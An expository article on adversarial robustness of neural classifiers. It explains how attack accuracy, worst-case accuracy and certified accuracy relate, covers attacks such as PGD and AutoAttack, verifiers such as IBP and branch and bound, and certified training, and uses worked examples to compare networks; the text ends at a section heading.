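# Certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and what it implies about empirical robustness

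## Attacks, certificates and the three accuracies

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. One way to measure it is to attack the classifier and count how many test inputs it still gets right. The other is to look for a mathematical proof, for each input, that no change within an agreed limit can make the classifier's answer wrong. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate, and the share of test inputs that have one is the certified accuracy.

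Most of this research uses image classifiers. An image classifier takes the pixel values x of a picture, computes a score f_j(x), called a logit, for each class j, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it differs only very slightly from one the classifier gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, by shifting the values in a photograph by 0.007, too little for a viewer to notice.

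To make "slightly" precise, researchers fix a perturbation set, meaning the changes an attacker may make. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which lets every pixel value move by at most ε, independently of all the others:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′_k − x_k| ≤ ε for every pixel value k }

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A radius of 8/255 lets each value move up to eight steps either way, so a red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Even if values change only in whole steps, a single picture has up to 17^3072 possible versions, too many to check one by one.

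The number of pixels also helps explain why such small changes cause errors. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear score with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worse direction shifts the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

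Three different numbers pass for "robust accuracy". All three are shares of the same N labelled test images (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). Write F(x) for the predicted class and a(x) for the altered image that a particular attack returns, always inside B_ε(x). Then:

- attack accuracy = (1/N) × the number of i for which F(a(x_i)) = y_i
- worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × the number of i for which F(x′) = y_i for every x′ in B_ε(x_i)
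- certified accuracy = (1/N) × the number of i for which a verifier proves that F(x′) = y_i for every x′ in B_ε(x_i)

Attack accuracy, which many papers call empirical robust accuracy, depends on the attack. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) and how long it runs. Worst-case accuracy depends only on the network, the data and ε. It is the number of most interest but is usually unknown, though under the right conditions it lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network gets right.

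Papers do not always use these names precisely. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of robust training methods, define adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs that are truly robust, which is worst-case accuracy. But they compute it by running attacks, so the figures they report are attack accuracies.

One quantity underlies all three. The margin of an altered image x′ with correct class y is

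m(x′) = f_y(x′) − the highest f_j(x′) among the other classes j,

and the network gets x′ right when the margin is positive. An image is robust exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in B_ε(x) is positive. Finding out whether it is turns out to be NP-complete, as Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, explain: every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points, so it can only overestimate the minimum. A verifier computes a number that provably lies at or below the minimum.

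### How attacks search, and what they miss

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper as the GoogLeNet example, takes a single step. It needs a loss L, typically cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

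x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

If the loss were linear in the pixels, no permitted change could increase it more than FGSM's, and FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. A deep network's loss is not linear, so the slope that the gradient gives at x may reverse before the step is complete. In that case, FGSM lands on a harmless corner of the box and never tests the harmful one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than optimality.

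Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box B_ε(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every pixel value by a small step in the direction of its sign.
3. Move any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
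4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 k times (hence the name PGD-k), and if time allows start again from a new random point.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and a search like this is unlikely to find them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from handwritten digits. At radius 0.1, a small network still classified an image as an "eight" after PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two".

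Many misses have more ordinary causes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes them to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no prediction, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust.

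Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls;
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from a ratio of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a misclassification;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

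An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A defence can resist one attack and fail against another. One published defence with a standard accuracy of 93.52% kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the ratio-loss attack. On another, the best single attack left 20.44% and the four together left 18.50%, because the attacks succeeded on different images. For all but one of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack. An image that passes may still have a nearby image that the model misclassifies and that none of the four attacks found.

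### How verifiers prove, and what they miss

A verifier takes the network, an image, its label and ε, and tries to prove that the margin stays positive throughout the box. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Certificates require a sound verifier, since a "proof" from an unsound one might be wrong. The verifier doesn't have to be complete, and completeness takes a lot of computation.

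A sound but incomplete verifier typically computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound certifies the image, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose. A complete verifier would settle the question with either a proof of robustness or an actual adversarial example.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the simplest incomplete verifier there is. It carries a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. For a layer that computes Wz + b, IBP takes the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each incoming range and computes

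μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The outgoing ranges run from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Between such layers most networks apply ReLU(h) = max(h, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since ReLU never decreases, IBP just applies it to both ends of the range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

A tiny example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network with one input has the margin

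m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where two separate hidden units, a₁ and a₂, compute the two ReLU terms, and x may lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. The terms cancel, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere and the input is robust. IBP arrives at something else:

| Quantity | Range according to IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x, the input to both units | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| a₁ = ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| a₂ = ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
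| m = 0.5 + a₁ − a₂ | −0.5 to 1.5 | always 0.5 |

In the last row, the midpoint is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the half-width is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP bounds the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. A margin of −0.5 is impossible, because it would require a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 together, and x would have to be both at most 0 and equal to 1. IBP includes it because it bounds each unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. The bounds are still sound, because the true margin lies between them. But the lower bound is not positive, so the input is not certified, and it counts the same in certified accuracy as an input with a real adversarial example.

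Tighter verifiers give better bounds but take more computation. A linear relaxation, for instance, encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so the bound reflects how the ReLU depends on its input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2. The worst combination then occurs at x = 0, where a₁ could be 0 and a₂ could be 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin. This improves on −0.5 but is still not enough to certify the prediction.

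A verifier can settle the case by splitting it into subproblems. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents branch and bound as a common framework for complete verification. The algorithm bounds each subproblem, discards those whose lower bound is positive, and splits the rest again. If it finds a point with a negative margin, it can stop, since that point is an adversarial example.

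Suppose we use IBP as the bounding step in the toy problem. On the half from −1 to 0, both ReLUs equal 0 and the bound is 0.5, so that half needs no further splitting. On the half from 0 to 1, the bound is again −0.5. Any piece of width w within that half has a bound of 0.5 − w, which is 0 for width 0.5 and 0.25 for width 0.25. The proof is therefore complete with five pieces, the half from −1 to 0 and four pieces of width 0.25.

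Cutting up the input this way is impractical with 3,072 pixel values, so verifiers for image networks usually split on the hidden units instead. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes splitting on a chosen ReLU, with its input negative in one branch and positive in the other. In the toy network, both units pass x through unchanged in the positive branch. A bounding method that keeps linear expressions can then cancel x against x, which gives 0.5, so two branches are enough.

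A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every problem only if it has enough time, and the number of branches can double with every ReLU whose sign is undecided. In the field's yearly contest, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound, and it also has a time limit on every problem. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a linear relaxation if it timed out, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. The certified accuracy from a complete verifier can therefore be lower than the worst-case accuracy, and a longer time limit may raise the certified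 accuracy.

### Training on a lower or an upper bound

Attacks and verifiers both have a second use, inside the training of the network. The loss that robust training would ideally minimise is the worst-case loss:

L_worst(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B_ε(x)

Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, so every practical method puts something cheaper in its place.

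Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the point x_adv that an attack returns, L_adv = L(f(x_adv), y). Since x_adv is just one point in the box, L_adv ≤ L_worst, so training minimizes a lower bound on L_worst. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has stopped finding the harmful points. In catastrophic overfitting, an extreme case of the second, a network trained on single-step attacks resists those attacks while its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero.

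De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe N-FGSM, a variant of FGSM that holds off this collapse at smaller radii. It first adds random noise to the image, typically up to 2ε per pixel value, then takes a step of size ε, and does not move the result back into the box. (Strictly speaking, a point outside the box no longer guarantees a lower bound on L_worst.)

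Certified training goes to the other side and minimises an upper bound. Let b_j be the lower bound that IBP gives for the score difference f_y − f_j over the whole box. The IBP loss is the ordinary loss with these pessimistic differences in place of the real ones. For cross-entropy that means

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−b_j)), with the sum over all wrong classes j,

and L_IBP ≥ L_worst. If L_IBP falls below log 2, about 0.693, every b_j must be positive, so the training image has its certificate. The toy network, read as a classifier with two classes, has a true loss of log(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 0.474, at every permitted input. Its IBP loss is log(1 + e^(0.5)), about 0.974.

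Pure IBP training produces networks that are easy to certify, because training and verification use the same bounds, but it also makes them less accurate. Training has to make the network robust and also adjust its weights so that a very crude bound is enough to prove that it is robust. In the toy network, this would mean shrinking the output weights on the two cancelling units from 1 to below 0.5, even though the larger weights do no harm. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues derived the conditions under which IBP bounds are exact in networks without activation functions. The researchers offer the severe restrictions these conditions place on the weights as an explanation for the lost accuracy.

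Hybrid losses relax this demand. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a coefficient α moves it continuously upwards from L_adv at α = 0 to the verifier's upper bound, here L_IBP, at α = 1. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP

Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which is the same as multiplying powers of them:

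L_Exp = L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

On the toy network with α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.724 and Exp-IBP gives 0.680. The gap grows when the interval bounds become very loose, as they tend to in deep networks. With L_adv = 1, L_IBP = 1,000 and α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives 100.9 and Exp-IBP about 2.

For α between 0 and 1, neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on L_worst. A low hybrid loss therefore doesn't certify robustness, and the certificates have to come from a verifier run after training. This approach became attractive once branch and bound could certify networks whose plain IBP bounds were too loose. Training only had to make the network certifiable by the stronger verifier and could otherwise focus on accuracy.

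The size of the gain depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best pure IBP result that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues list has 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 80.11% and 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures are 48.94% and 34.97% for IBP, and 53.35% and 35.44% for MTL-IBP. Standard accuracy still rises by more than four points at this radius, but certified accuracy rises by only half a point. That is weak evidence of an improvement in certified accuracy, because they tuned on the evaluation images, as is customary in the field. The useful values of α for MTL-IBP also depend on the radius. They lie between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 and around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and training has to do more to make the network verifiable.

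In the same experiments, the hybrid settings that came closest to a branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss did not reliably give the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This is evidence against the previously common assumption that hybrids do better because they approximate that loss more closely. Careful tuning also seems to account for a good part of the reported progress. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the main methods over the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were smaller than the original papers suggest, especially at larger radii, and that no single method was best everywhere.

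## What the inequality proves and what it leaves open

Certified accuracy is never higher than worst-case accuracy, which is never higher than attack accuracy. We can prove this one image at a time, assuming that the verifier is sound, that the attack stays inside the permitted box, and that both use the same network, labelled images and ε.

Let c_i be 1 if image i counts towards certified accuracy and 0 otherwise, and define w_i and a_i the same way for worst-case accuracy and attack accuracy.

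If c_i = 1, then w_i = 1, because a sound verifier never proves a falsehood. If w_i = 1, then a_i = 1, because the attack's image is one of the points in B_ε(x_i) and the network is right at all of them. So c_i ≤ w_i ≤ a_i for every image. Adding these up over all N images and dividing by N gives

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The proof assumes only that the attack respects the limit, so the certificate also covers attacks not yet invented. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove a more general version, in which the attacker may choose at random among the permitted changes and the images come from a probability distribution instead of a fixed test set. They state the theorem with a strict "<", but their proof gives only "≤", which is the correct sign because the accuracies can be equal. For example, a network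 that answers "cat" to every image gets exactly the cat pictures right. No attack can change its answers, and even IBP can prove this, so all three accuracies are the same.

Standard accuracy is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, but it is usually a loose one. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) studies attackers who may repaint a small region of the image. It starts with certified accuracy as the lower bound and standard accuracy as the upper bound, then runs an attack to lower the upper bound.

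Since c_i ≤ w_i ≤ a_i, every image belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Verifier finds a proof | Network is robust here | Image survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | yes | yes | yes |
| Missed proof | no | yes | yes |
| Missed attack | no | no | yes |
| Broken | no | no | no |

Certified accuracy counts the proved images. Worst-case accuracy adds the missed proofs, and attack accuracy adds the missed attacks as well.

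Averaging over images gives the exact worst case only because the attacker can choose a new change for each image. In data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, a single attack applies to the whole test set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an example with two test samples, where the attacker has enough budget to flip either prediction but not both. Neither sample is certified, so the share of certified samples is 0%, yet accuracy can't fall below 50%. Under poisoning, the share of certified samples is still a valid lower bound on accuracy, but it can be below the true worst-case accuracy.

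### Combining attacks and combining verifiers

An evaluator who runs several attacks, as in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, counts only the images that survive all of them. This gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case accuracy than the best single attack does, provided the other attacks break some images that the best one misses. Suppose one attack breaks 600 of 1,000 images and another breaks 580, including 40 that the first missed. The first attack alone leaves 400 images, and the two together leave 360. The combined result is still an upper bound because every broken image is vulnerable.

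When several sound verifiers are combined, an image counts as certified if any of them proves it robust. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a verifier that rewrites the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that might be either on or off. It is complete in principle, but they stop it after 1,200 seconds per image. They test it on a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units that classifies MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. At ε = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, their verifier certifies 69.19% of the images. An older and less precise verifier, based on a semidefinite relaxation, certifies 65.23%. These include 372 images on which the newer verifier ran out of time, so the two together certify 72.91%.

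The solver also returns adversarial examples, which reduce this network's accuracy from 88.49% under PGD to 85.64%. The network's worst-case accuracy therefore lies between 72.91% and 85.64%.

Adding a sound verifier or a permitted attack can narrow the range but never widen it. An unsound verifier can make the lower bound invalid, because the combined count would include all its false proofs.

The inequality can also be used to check for mistakes. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, check that their networks' accuracy under AutoAttack is above their certified accuracy at every radius, and take this as a sign that the certificates are correct. This is a fairly weak sign, because a faulty verifier could issue hundreds of false certificates and certified accuracy could still be the lower of the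 two. Checking image by image is much stricter, because if a permitted attack succeeds on a certified image, something is wrong even if the totals are in the right order.

### The matching chain for losses

Training losses obey the same kind of inequality. For a single image,

L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP.

The left-hand inequality holds because the attack loss is the loss at a single permitted point. For the right-hand inequality, cross-entropy depends only on the score differences f_y − f_j and falls as any of them rises. IBP replaces each difference with a lower bound on its minimum over the permitted points, so the resulting loss is at least the true loss at every permitted point. Any sound verifier that bounds the score differences gives an upper bound on the loss in the same way. Both inequalities also hold for averages over a dataset.

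An expressive loss moves continuously from one end of this chain to the other as α varies, so for every image there is some α at which it equals the worst-case loss exactly. That α differs from image to image, and finding it requires computing the worst-case loss.

The accuracies and the losses are connected, but only loosely. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.693) means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the answer is right. A cross-entropy above log 10 (about 2.303) means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class must be ahead. In between, the answer may be right or wrong. Every image without an IBP certificate thus has an IBP loss of at least log 2, which gives a guarantee for the whole test set:

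share of images without a certificate ≤ (average IBP loss) / log 2.

An average IBP loss of 0.35 guarantees a certified accuracy of at least 49.5%, but an average above 0.693 guarantees nothing. The attack loss gives no such guarantee at any value, because a low value may only mean that the attack failed.

Even an attack that finds the highest loss in the box can miss an adversarial example. Suppose there are three classes and the box contains two versions of an image. In the first, the correct class has probability 0.34 and the others have 0.33 each, so the classifier is right with a loss of 1.08. In the second, the correct class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.55, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. If 1.08 is the highest loss in the box, an attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the first version, and the evaluator counts the image as correctly classified under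 attack. An attack that minimises the margin would not have this problem.

### What the gap consists of

The difference between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of images in the two middle groups of the table:

attack accuracy − certified accuracy = missed attacks + missed proofs.

Missed attacks come from a weak attack and missed proofs from a loose verifier. To tell how much each contributes, one needs the worst-case accuracy itself. Tjeng and colleagues computed it for four small convolutional networks of the same design, each trained with a certified loss for a different radius on MNIST. Their solver settled every one of the test images, and they also list the accuracy under PGD and the best certificate from earlier work. Converted from error rates to accuracies, in per cent, the results are:

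| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Worst-case accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy | Missed attacks | Missed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

Missed attacks make up about 16% of the gap at ε = 0.1 and 42% at ε = 0.4, where PGD overstates the network's robustness by almost ten points. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD is far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one is barely within the permitted radius.

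How the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack divides into missed proofs and missed attacks depends on the verifier as much as on the attack. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested two verifiers based on linear relaxations. One sets its bounds with a fast greedy rule, and the other finds the best bound that any layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind can give. On a network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.3, accuracy under PGD is 42.71% and the exact worst-case accuracy is 40.15%, so missed attacks account for 2.56 points of the gap with either verifier. The greedy verifier certifies 33.15%, which leaves a gap of 9.56 points, of which 7.00 are missed proofs and about a quarter are missed attacks. The optimal relaxation certifies 39.83%, which narrows the gap to 2.88 points, about nine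 tenths of them missed attacks.

Most papers report only the certified accuracy and the attack accuracy. These two numbers don't determine how much of the gap between them comes from robust images the verifier failed to certify and how much from vulnerable images the attack failed to break. Suppose that a verifier certifies 300 images out of 1,000 and 500 survive the attack. The other 200 survivors were neither broken by the attack nor certified by the verifier. The worst-case accuracy is 50% if all 200 are robust, in which case the whole gap is due to the verifier, and 30% if all are vulnerable, in which case it is due to the attack.

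Lai and colleagues certify robustness within an ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel value. Their network is built so that its scores can't change by more than a known constant L times the length of the input change. If the correct class leads by a margin m, no change shorter than m / (√2 L) can overturn the answer. This bound is quick to compute, but it can be loose wherever the network is less sensitive than L allows. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack are 69.9% and 76.1% at radius 36/255, 55.3% and 69.7% at 72/255, and 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255. The gap grows from 6.2 to 22.2 points. The looseness of the certificate may well explain this growth, but the MNIST results show that the number of missed attacks can also grow with the radius.

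Sometimes the range is too wide to be informative. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a text classifier whose robust accuracy has a lower bound of 0%, from IBP, and an upper bound of about 50%, from attacks.

The same problem arises when researchers measure distances instead of accuracies. An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a verifier gives a lower bound. For the MNIST networks without certified training that Salman and colleagues tested, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out that both bounds can be arbitrarily far from the true distance, which is why its experiments use an exact solver, on networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Tjeng and colleagues also computed exact distances, so they could measure the verifiers'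 error separately from the attacks'. In one ℓ∞ comparison, the best certified distance was less than half the true one.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) isolates missed proofs in another way, by testing verifiers on instances already known to be robust. A verifier that fails to prove one of them robust has missed a proof, because no attack on that instance can succeed.

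### Inferences that do not follow

Low certified accuracy does not imply low robustness. Salman and colleagues list a network with one hidden layer of 500 units for which the greedy verifier certifies only 32.50% of test images at ε = 0.1. The optimal layer-by-layer relaxation raises this to 39.86%. But the mixed-integer solver certifies 69.19%, so the network's worst-case accuracy is more than twice what the greedy verifier could prove. (The test error, PGD error and solver bounds match those of Tjeng and colleagues' 500-unit network to two decimals. It is almost certainly the same network, although the two papers describe its training differently.)

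If these results are for the same network, most of the 55.99-point gap between the greedy verifier's 32.50% and the 88.49% under PGD can be attributed to missed proofs or missed attacks, even though the solver ran out of time on some images. At least 40.41 points are images that the greedy verifier failed to certify but the solver or the semidefinite verifier proved robust. At least 2.85 points are images where PGD failed to find an adversarial example but the solver found one. The remaining 12.73 points are unresolved.

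Improving the relaxation a little isn't enough either. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute optimal relaxations, and the certificates still stayed far from the upper bounds for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. A low certificate from a verifier of this kind is weak evidence about any network that wasn't trained to be verifiable.

A higher certified accuracy does not imply a higher accuracy under attack either. The inequality relates a network's accuracy under attack only to that network's own certified accuracy. In experiments by De Palma, Durand and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the two measures ranked two training methods in opposite orders. Networks trained with pure IBP averaged 29.02% certified accuracy and 29.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, while networks trained with Exp-IBP, tuned for accuracy under attack, averaged 0% and 38.44%.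 The certificates came from IBP, so a stronger verifier might certify higher accuracy for the Exp-IBP networks.

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* similarly reports that, across a family of models, accuracy under attack was highly correlated with standard accuracy but not with certified accuracy. The models that were most accurate under attack tended to base each local decision on a slightly larger area of the image than the models with the highest certified accuracy.

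A small gain in certified accuracy does not necessarily bring an equal gain in accuracy under attack. In the clearest example, switching from the greedy verifier to the optimal relaxation raised the 500-unit network's certified accuracy by 7.36 points, but its accuracy under PGD did not change because the network was the same.

Changing the training method doesn't raise certified accuracy and accuracy under attack equally either. Lai and colleagues collect published CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for three certified-training methods. TAPS has 34.6% certified accuracy and 34.8% accuracy under attack, IBP has 35.3% and 35.4%, and SABR has 35.3% and 35.7%. Going from TAPS to either IBP or SABR adds 0.7 points of certified accuracy, but accuracy under attack rises by 0.6 points with IBP and 0.9 with SABR. Differences this small are poor evidence about which method is best, but they are enough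 to rule out a fixed ratio between the two gains.

### When the bounds settle a comparison

There is one kind of comparison that the bounds do settle. Write W for worst-case accuracy, C for certified accuracy and A for attack accuracy, and compare two networks, 1 and 2, on the same images and with the same perturbation set. If C₁ > A₂, then

W₁ ≥ C₁ > A₂ ≥ W₂,

so network 1 is more robust than network 2 on these images. More generally, the difference in worst-case accuracy satisfies

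C₁ − A₂ ≤ W₁ − W₂ ≤ A₁ − C₂.

Network 1 wins if the left-hand side is positive, and network 2 wins if the right-hand side is negative. Otherwise the bounds can't rule out a tie, and usually they can't rule out a win for either network.

This also shows how much of a gain in certified accuracy is guaranteed to be a gain in robust accuracy. If an old network has a certified accuracy of 30% and an attack accuracy of 34%, a new one with a certified accuracy of 33% may be no more robust, but one with a certified accuracy of 36% must have a robust accuracy at least two points higher than the old network's.

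Consider four networks, each tested on 1,000 images:

| Network | Images with a certificate | Images that survive the attack | Range for the worst-case count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 360 | 350 to 360 |
| B | 0 | 400 | 0 to 400 |
| C | 370 | not needed | 370 or more |
| D | not needed | 365 | 365 or fewer |

The bounds don't settle whether A or B is more robust. A's worst-case count minus B's could be anything from −50 to 360. If B's true count is 390, B is more robust than A, and if it is 200, A is more robust. Comparing only certificates would favor A and comparing only attack results would favor B, but neither comparison is a proof. The bounds also attach no probabilities to the values between them, so they don't justify taking the middle of B's range, 200, as a best guess.

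More work on B could settle which model is more robust. A stronger attack that leaves fewer than 350 of B's images correctly classified would prove that A is, and a stronger verifier that certifies more than 360 of them would prove that B is. Further attacks on A would change little, because its range is only ten images wide.

The comparison between C and D is settled, because at least 370 of C's images are robust and at most 365 of D's are, so C leads by at least five. The proof doesn't use C's attack accuracy or D's certified accuracy. A weak attack on D would leave D with a higher attack accuracy and make the rule harder to satisfy, but it couldn't make the rule give a wrong answer. An evaluator who wants to show that one network is more robust than another should therefore use the verification time on the network expected to be more robust and the attack time on the other.

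C's lead over D is smallest if all of C's uncertified images are vulnerable and all of D's surviving images are robust. The lead is then 370 − 365 = 5 images, however the two sets overlap, so knowing which images have certificates and which ones the attack broke doesn't raise this minimum.

C's win also applies only to the worst case, so D may still do better under a particular attack. Under a weak single-step attack, C might classify 450 images correctly and D 500. This is consistent with the certificates, since a stronger attack had already cut D to 365.

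### From two networks to two training methods

C's lead over D is a fact about two particular networks and 1,000 particular images, but researchers usually want to show that one training method produces more robust networks than another, on new images as well.

New images bring in sampling error. Mangal and colleagues note that standard results such as Hoeffding's inequality connect the certified accuracy on a test set with the certified accuracy on the distribution behind it. For a fixed network and N independent test images that played no part in training or tuning, the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

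true certified accuracy ≥ measured certified accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

At 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.2 points for 10,000. C's measured 37.0% therefore guarantees only about 33.1% on new images. D's 36.5% under attack must also be raised by a similar amount, so this calculation can't show that C's half-point lead would hold on new images.

Training is also random, because the initial weights and the order of the images vary from run to run, and some methods are much more sensitive to this than others. De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 five times with N-FGSM, the single-step attack with added noise. At ε = 16/255, the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.13%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.43 points. The interval includes impossible negative accuracies, and its width reflects catastrophic overfitting.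 A single run could have given a figure near zero or one far above the average. PGD with five steps gave 18.19% ± 0.32 in the same setting, so a single run would have been a reasonable guide for that method.

Certificates can vary just as much from one random seed to another. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* trained text classifiers with three seeds each. After one form of fine-tuning, two of the three runs of a GRU (a recurrent network) gave the same answer to every document, so their certified accuracy equalled their standard accuracy. The third run had no certificates. With only one run, the method would have looked either perfectly verifiable or completely unverifiable, depending on the seed.

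The rule for comparing two networks also works for comparing two methods if each accuracy is averaged over training runs, because the inequality holds in every run and therefore for the averages. If method 1's average certified accuracy is higher than method 2's average attack accuracy, method 1 has the higher average worst-case accuracy. But these averages are estimates from a limited number of runs. If C's certified count and D's surviving count each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 images, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 14, nearly three times the lead of five. Each method would need about 32 runs for an average lead of five to reach two standard errors.

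## Conditions under which the lower bound fails

A measured attack accuracy can come out lower than a reported certified accuracy. This doesn't refute the inequality. It means that at least one of the conditions behind it failed:

- The certificates and the attack concern the same network.
- They use the same test images.
- They judge answers by the same labels.
- Every change the attack makes lies in the perturbation set that the verifier covered.
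- The verifier is sound, in its code as well as in its mathematics.
- The network under attack runs on the arithmetic that the verifier assumed.

### Networks, images and labels

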